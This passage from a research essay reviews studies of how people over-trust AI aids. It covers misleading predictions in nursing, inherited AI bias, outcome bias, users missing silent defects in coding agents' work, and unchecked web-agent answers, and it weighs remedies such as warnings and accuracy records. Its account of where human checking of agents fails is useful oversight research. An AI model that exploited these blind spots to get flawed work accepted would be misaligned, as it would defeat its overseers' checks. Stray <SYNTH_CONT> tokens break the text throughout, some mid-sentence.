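Users who notice an error afterwards can correct their trust, but they have to catch it beforehand to prevent harm. Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, studied how misleading predictions affect nurses' judgement. They asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to assess ten past intensive care cases and rate their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. Depending on the condition, participants had no AI help, a predicted risk of an emergency, AI annotations on the patient's data, or both.

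*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), the researchers' article for AI Frontiers, reports that participants distinguished emergencies from other cases 53 to 67 per cent better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96 to 120 per cent worse when they were most misleading. On this measure, a fall of 100 per cent would mean that participants' ratings no longer separated the two kinds of case, and a larger fall would mean that they worried more about patients who were not emergencies than about those who were.

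These figures describe the most extreme predictions, so the average effect would be smaller. They also measure shifts in concern, not how often a nurse would have acted on wrong advice. The algorithm did poorly on some cases that nurses found easy on their own, and participants misjudged those same cases when its predictions misled them. This makes *c* hard to estimate, because we cannot work out how many errors people will catch from how well they do alone.

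The annotations sometimes contradicted the prediction, so they might have helped participants spot a bad one, but they had little effect once the prediction was on the screen. Michael Rayo, quoted in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), said the prediction "swept everything else away".

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, come closer to measuring how often people follow wrong advice. In their study, 169 psychology students classified images of tissue as healthy or diseased by judging whether each contained more dark or more light cells. For half the students, a fictitious AI labelled each image. Its labels were right for 50 of the 60 images and wrong for the other ten, which all had the same proportions of dark and light cells.

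Students with the AI misclassified an average of 2.2 of those ten images, so they caught about 78 per cent of the AI's errors, close to the 80 per cent in the first example. Students working alone misclassified an average of 0.7. Results varied widely among students with the AI, with a standard deviation of 3.2, so many must have copied few or none of the errors while others copied most of them.

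The students who copied more errors also tended to think the AI was more accurate (a correlation of 0.56). Missing its errors may have made them think so, or they may have checked less closely because they already thought it was accurate. Both effects would be part of the loop from good results to less checking, but a correlation measured once, at the end, cannot distinguish between them.

In later experiments in the series, people who had worked with the AI kept making its mistakes after it stopped advising them, which Vicente and Matute describe as inheriting the AI's bias. A user who has picked up an aid's mistakes has lost the independent judgement needed to catch them, so *c* could fall even if the user checks as carefully as before.

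### Near misses

People may notice that something went wrong and still count the outcome as a success. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked people to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a failure, or a near miss, in which chance helped to avert a failure. The participants, who included students and NASA employees and contractors, rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and both ratings differed significantly from those after a failure.

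People were less forgiving in the memory test, where even harmless errors clearly lowered trust. The manager's mission succeeded by chance, whereas users of the memory aid avoided harm by rejecting its advice. Having to overrule the aid may have made its error harder to ignore.

In a second set of studies, people who knew about a near miss chose a riskier option than people who did not. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether the first group had sensibly lowered their estimate of the risk, since the absence of a disaster can be weak evidence that one was unlikely. They concluded that people felt safer without necessarily thinking failure was less likely. If users of automated aids react the same way, they could correctly say that an aid is wrong three times in ten and still feel safe enough to stop checking it.

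Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, extended this work to hazards such as hurricanes and oil spills, where earlier near misses may help explain why people are unprepared. As the title suggests, a near miss does not always make people more reckless. Findings about managers and hurricanes also may not apply to automated aids, and a user who can check each piece of advice against the truth has less reason to rely on a feeling of safety.

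### Checking the finished work of AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps and returns the finished work, so the user decides whether to accept a result instead of whether to follow advice. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) write in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* that research on how people actually oversee AI in their work is only beginning, and that most experiments use rather artificial checking tasks.

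One such experiment, reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), comes close to testing masked errors. In it, 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that an automatic check caught in two others, and had a "silent" defect that the check missed in the remaining two. Participants had to pass the check before moving on, but the instructions warned them that it covered only basic functions.

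Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result, or 39 per cent, close to the lower catch rate in the worked example. Beginners fixed 17 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, but these groups had only six and seven people. People who often used AI agents did no better than the rest.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than the compulsory check, but their extra checks often could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a member's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Participants produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35 tasks and recognised what it meant in 30 of those.

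When participants missed a silent defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 per cent of cases. Their confidence was nearly as high as when they had found and fixed the defect. They spent about half as long on the task (5.8 minutes against 10.8), although some of the extra time presumably went on the repair. Dissanayake and colleagues measured confidence in the solution, not trust in the agent, although someone who thinks that faulty code is fine probably also thinks that the agent did well.

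After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. They fixed 28 per cent of silent defects before this feedback and 51 per cent after it, so learning about hidden errors may have improved their checking. But they also had more practice by then, and the feedback may have made them unusually suspicious. One participant said of an unexpected failure, "That made me think there might be a trap in the questions". A programmer at work would have less reason to suspect a trap.

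After a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the very next task, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This would fit the loop, since a single success would have been enough to make people relax. But the second group contained only six people, and participants fixed about 40 per cent of silent defects overall, whether these came before or after a visible failure. If the warning had just worn off, detection should have returned to about 40 per cent, but it fell to 9 per cent. Chance probably accounts for part of the contrast, which Dissanayake and colleagues call suggestive.

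Users of agents that search the web have to find other kinds of error. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. In the first study, one task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 answers were wrong. In six attempts the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and they did not get the right answer either.

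Several participants focused on the final answer, or checked further only if something in it seemed unlikely. Such users have no reason to check a saving that is wrong but plausible. One participant noticed that the agent was not using the official website, but said, "I'm just gonna trust it". A family that relied on the agent's answer to buy the passes might never discover the mistake.

Seeing a summary of an agent's work does not always help people catch its errors. In the second study, participants judged the agent's finished answers using one of three summaries of its work. They correctly assessed 39 per cent of the wrong answers when the summary was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 per cent when it listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because each summary came with different tasks. But people who accepted a wrong answer often explained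 that the agent's process looked reasonable, so they may have approved a sensible plan without noticing that the agent had carried it out badly.

In the third study, participants found errors faster with a new display, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent's answer than people using the old display. The study had only 12 participants, so the size of this effect is very uncertain. If the effect is real, a display that makes checking feel easier could strengthen the loop by making users more confident in answers whose errors they missed.

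The laboratory studies involve few people, and researchers planted or expected the errors. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) instead covers 9,830 conversations with the company's AI model, Claude, during one week in January 2026. About 12 per cent produced a finished piece of work such as a document or an app. In these conversations, users gave more detailed instructions but were less likely to check facts (by 3.7 percentage points), question Claude's reasoning (3.1 points) or point out missing context (5.2 points).

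The differences are small, and people may have had good reasons for them. For example, facts matter less in designing an app than in a legal analysis. Users may also have run the code or shown the draft to a colleague, which Anthropic could not observe. The index measures how people behaved in the conversation, not whether Claude's work was right, so we can't use it to count the errors they missed.

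## Ways to judge advice apart from its result

Researchers have tried several ways to stop results from distorting how people judge others' decisions. For automated aids, they have studied feedback on accuracy and warnings about errors. None of the studies discussed here tested whether a remedy reduces outcome bias towards an automated aid, so applying these remedies to aids involves some guesswork.

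### Telling people to ignore the outcome

The easiest remedy is to tell people to disregard the result. The original experiments are discouraging, because people who said outcomes should not count still let them affect their ratings. Baron and Hershey concluded that understanding the bias is not enough to eliminate it. However, most of the participants who admitted being influenced said they had not thought much about outcomes until they read the questions at the end. They had been told to rate the quality of the thinking, but not explicitly to disregard the result. A clear instruction beforehand might work better than having people agree afterwards that outcomes should not count.

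An instruction to ignore the outcome would also need to give a reason, because people might not follow it if they disagree. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, most people thought the outcome should count.

Some research on such remedies concerns lawsuits against auditors after a company has failed. Clarkson, Emby and Watt (2002), in *Debiasing the outcome effect*, studied the role of instructions in this setting. In *The mitigation of hindsight bias in judges' evaluation of auditor decisions* (1997), one method of reducing the bias brought the ratings of judges who knew of a bad outcome back to about the level of those who knew no outcome. Professionals can therefore overcome at least some of the effect when they judge people. The method may have worked by correcting the judges' estimate of how likely the failure had been, which would not help someone who already knows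 the odds.

Telling users to ignore the outcome when they judge an automated aid makes sense only if they can find out whether its advice was right. Otherwise, they have little besides the outcome to judge it by.

### Rating the advice before the result

If people rate advice before they know the outcome, the outcome cannot affect their rating. This is why the principals in Tilburg who chose the reward before the draw did not reward luck.

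Users who rate advice early might also keep their later ratings close to the first. In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, many participants repeated the rating they remembered giving to the other version of a case. But a user could keep the same rating and still stop following the aid after a loss. Some students in the card-deck experiment similarly changed how willing they were to rely on a classmate they still called average.

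Early rating is harder to apply to aids because users usually don't yet know whether the advice is right. They can only rate how plausible it looks, and a plausible wrong diagnosis would score well. A better time to ask for the rating would be after users learn whether the advice was right but before they learn the final outcome. This requires a gap between the two, as when a biopsy shows that an aid misread a scan months before anyone knows how the patient will fare. The memory test has no such gap, because users learn both when they find out which picture was right.

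### Comparing two decisions side by side

People gave outcomes more weight when they saw a lucky bad decision next to an unlucky good one than when they saw only one of the two, according to *Overcoming the outcome bias* (Sezer, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). The researchers had expected the comparison to make the role of luck obvious. Their participants evaluated someone whose fair intentions had led to a bad outcome, someone whose selfish intentions had led to a good one, or both together. The extra weight on outcomes affected how participants rewarded and punished others, how much they valued dealing with them again, and how they recommended dividing funds between investment managers.

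Drawing attention to intentions before revealing the outcomes helped people who saw both cases side by side. Sezer and colleagues take this as a sign that comparing cases makes it harder to attend to intentions. Gino is one of the paper's authors, but the other three state on Many Co-Authors that Gino collected none of the data.

Comparing the same decision with two different outcomes may work better. In the bypass case, ratings differed less between success and failure when each person rated both versions than when each person saw only one, although the two studies differed in other ways too. An aid could show its user two similar errors, one harmless and one harmful, and prompt the user to judge whether either is stronger evidence that the aid is inaccurate. Because an aid has no intentions to emphasise, it could instead show the evidence behind its advice before revealing the results.

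### Holding people to account for the process

An organisation can also ask people to justify how they reached a decision instead of rewarding them for the result. Baron and Hershey suggest re-analysing decisions that turn out badly using only what the decision-maker knew at the time. This protects people who took sensible risks. But an organisation that reviews only its failures will miss bad decisions that happened to end well, including accepting an aid's advice without checking it. Reviewing a random sample of all decisions would catch some of these.

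Reviewers who know the result may be influenced by it even when asked to focus on the process. The supervisors who marked trainee doctors commented almost entirely on reasoning, but their marks still depended on what happened to the patient. Hiding the result until the reviewer has given a mark would avoid this.

Reviews of this kind take time, and ignoring the result discards useful information when the reviewer can't see the whole process. A doctor may have noticed something about a patient and not written it down, and a run of good results would be some evidence of that. People may also learn to produce checks that only look thorough. In the programming experiment, participants' extra checks often failed to expose the defect, so a reviewer who only counted checks would have rated the participants too highly.

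### Showing whether the advice was right

An aid's display can report the accuracy of its advice separately from the success of the task. Participants in the memory test had to infer the advice's accuracy from the task's success. A line reading "the aid's advice was wrong" would have made harmless errors harder to overlook.

But people do not always respond to such feedback. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people worked on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. On each of 30 trials, they saw an AI's answer, chose whether to use it, learned whether it was right and then estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to be right in future. The estimate did not change in 67.3 per cent of trials.

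On average, the estimates moved about half as far as they should have under the ordinary rules of probability. Counting only trials in which people changed their estimate, the figure was about 95 per cent. People were more likely to change their estimate when the AI's result was further from what they had expected. Biswas and colleagues caution that people who gave the same answer may have changed their mind slightly or rounded their answer.

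The averages in the memory test could hide a similar mixture. Trust may have fallen less after harmless errors because everyone reacted a little less, or because more people left their mark where it was. Researchers could take a first look at outcome bias using public data from the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, although it was not designed to test for it. They could compare how estimates changed after wrong answers that people had used and after wrong answers they had rejected. As in the memory test, this comparison would mix the effect of the outcome with the effect of having followed the advice.

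With a running record, users would not have to remember each trial. For the middle aid in the memory test, the final record would be "right in 32 of 40 trials", regardless of how many of the eight errors did harm. None of the experiments with aids described here tested whether such a record reduces outcome bias. The record would also be unreliable early on, because an aid that is right 80 per cent of the time has about a one in eight chance of being right in six or fewer of its first ten trials, and a one in nine chance of being right in all ten.

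A record that counts only the errors users discover would also make an aid with careless users look more accurate than it is. To avoid this, someone would have to check a random sample of its advice against the truth, whether or not the tasks went well. If the aid is right 80 per cent of the time, an accuracy estimate from 100 checks would usually be within about 8 percentage points of that figure.

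### Warning users that the AI makes mistakes

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested warnings in three experiments. They reused their earlier tissue-classification task, and the fictitious AI was again wrong about ten of the 60 images. The table shows how often participants misclassified those ten.

| What participants read about the AI's errors | Experiment 1 (175 people) | Experiment 2 (198 people) | Experiment 3 (243 people) |
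|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29% | 30% | 35% |
| 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | – | – |
| 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% | – | – |
| AI systems can be biased and make mistakes | – | 17% | 32% |
| The same warning, but no help from the AI | – | – | 4% |

The general warning significantly reduced these errors in the second experiment (*p* = .005) but not in the third, which used the same message. In the first experiment, people who read that 20 per cent of the recommendations were wrong made significantly fewer errors than the uninformed group only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase. Vicente and Matute recommend stating the error rate instead of the accuracy rate, but the difference between the groups given each rate was not significant.

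In the third experiment, after the AI stopped advising them, participants who had been warned still misclassified 15 per cent of images of the type it had got wrong. The figure was 24 per cent for participants who had not been warned and 6 per cent for those who had never had the AI's help. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning protected people's later decisions, because only the unwarned group did significantly worse than the group without help. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, which weakens the evidence for this conclusion.

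People can know how often an AI errs without knowing when it is wrong. In the first experiment, the uninformed group estimated the AI's error rate at 22 per cent, closer to the true 17 per cent than either informed group, but copied the most errors. Even an accurate running record could fail to help people spot individual errors.

Warnings might reduce the number of masked errors. In the second experiment, 93 per cent of warned participants said they had noticed errors by the AI, compared with 82 per cent of the others. In the third, the figures were 85 and 81 per cent. But people who notice an error may still judge it unfairly, and none of the three experiments compared errors that ended well with errors that ended badly. Warnings can also mislead people. In a study by Gaba and colleagues, cited by Vicente and Matute, people were less likely to trust a fair model when it came with a warning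 about bias.

### Predicting trust from trial to trial

A model of how trust normally changes could help detect when a user is reacting to luck. In Guo and Yang's Beta model, from *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, each person has two weights, *w*ₛ and *w*𝒻. A success adds *w*ₛ to *α*, a failure adds *w*𝒻 to *β*, and expected trust is *α* ÷ (*α* + *β*).

Suppose *α* is 30 and *β* is 20, so trust is 60 on a scale of 100, and a failure counts twice as much as a success (*w*ₛ = 1, *w*𝒻 = 2). A success raises trust to 60.8 and a failure lowers it to 57.7. With repeated use, trust settles at:

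long-run trust = *r* × *w*ₛ ÷ (*r* × *w*ₛ + (1 − *r*) × *w*𝒻)

Here *r* is how often the robot succeeds. With these weights, trust in a robot that succeeds 80 per cent of the time would settle at about 67. If we read trust as an estimate of reliability, only someone who weights successes and failures equally ends up calibrated.

Guo and Yang tested the Beta model on 39 people who each completed 100 trials with drones that looked for threats. The model learned from each person's first ten trust ratings and one in every ten after that, and its predictions were typically off by about 7 points out of 100. Those of a version of Lee and Moray's older model were off by about 10. The Beta model was less accurate for people whose trust swung widely, and four participants reported very low trust almost throughout.

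The model only registers whether the robot succeeded, so it treats harmless and harmful errors alike. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) defines success in the model by results. A simulated soldier searches buildings, and a robot recommends whether to send in an armoured vehicle first, which is safer but slower. The recommendation counts as a success if the soldier does at least as well as he would have with the alternative. If the robot recommends the vehicle and the building is empty, the advice counts as a failure, even if the precaution was sensible.

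In the simulation, a very cautious robot therefore earned little trust where threats were rare, even from an equally cautious soldier. This illustrates how judging by results could damage trust in good advice, but it is not evidence that people do this, because the researchers programmed the soldier to judge by results. The model also ignores whether the soldier followed the advice, so it still cannot distinguish a harmless error from a harmful one. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) presents another variant, which replaces success or failure with a continuous score at each step of a task. This could help represent how serious an error was.

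To represent the final outcome, Guo and Yang's model would need separate failure weights for errors that ended well and errors that ended badly. If trust stood at 70 before both kinds of error in the memory test, the average losses of 3.7 and 5.0 points would imply that harmful errors carried about 38 per cent more weight. Fitting the weights to each trial would account for differences in earlier trust, which the averages do not. Separating the effect of the outcome from the effect of following the advice would require another term in the model, for whether the user followed it, and an experiment in which chance settles the outcome. Guo and Yang also assume that users learn at once whether the robot succeeded, so to cover masked errors, the model would have to make trust depend on what the user believes happened.

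Such models can also predict people's decisions. *Learning to Trust* (2026) models how people learn what an AI's stated confidence means, and its predictions matched 75 per cent of their decisions, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. At the start, people believed the AI was right about 65 per cent of the time when it reported 50 per cent confidence. Adding the final outcome to such a model could show whether bad luck changes people's decisions as well as their ratings of the aid.

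An aid that could detect when its user was reacting to bad luck might respond by showing its accuracy record. Current models of trust are probably too imprecise to detect this after a single error, since the typical prediction error of Guo and Yang's model was more than five times the 1.3-point gap in the memory test.
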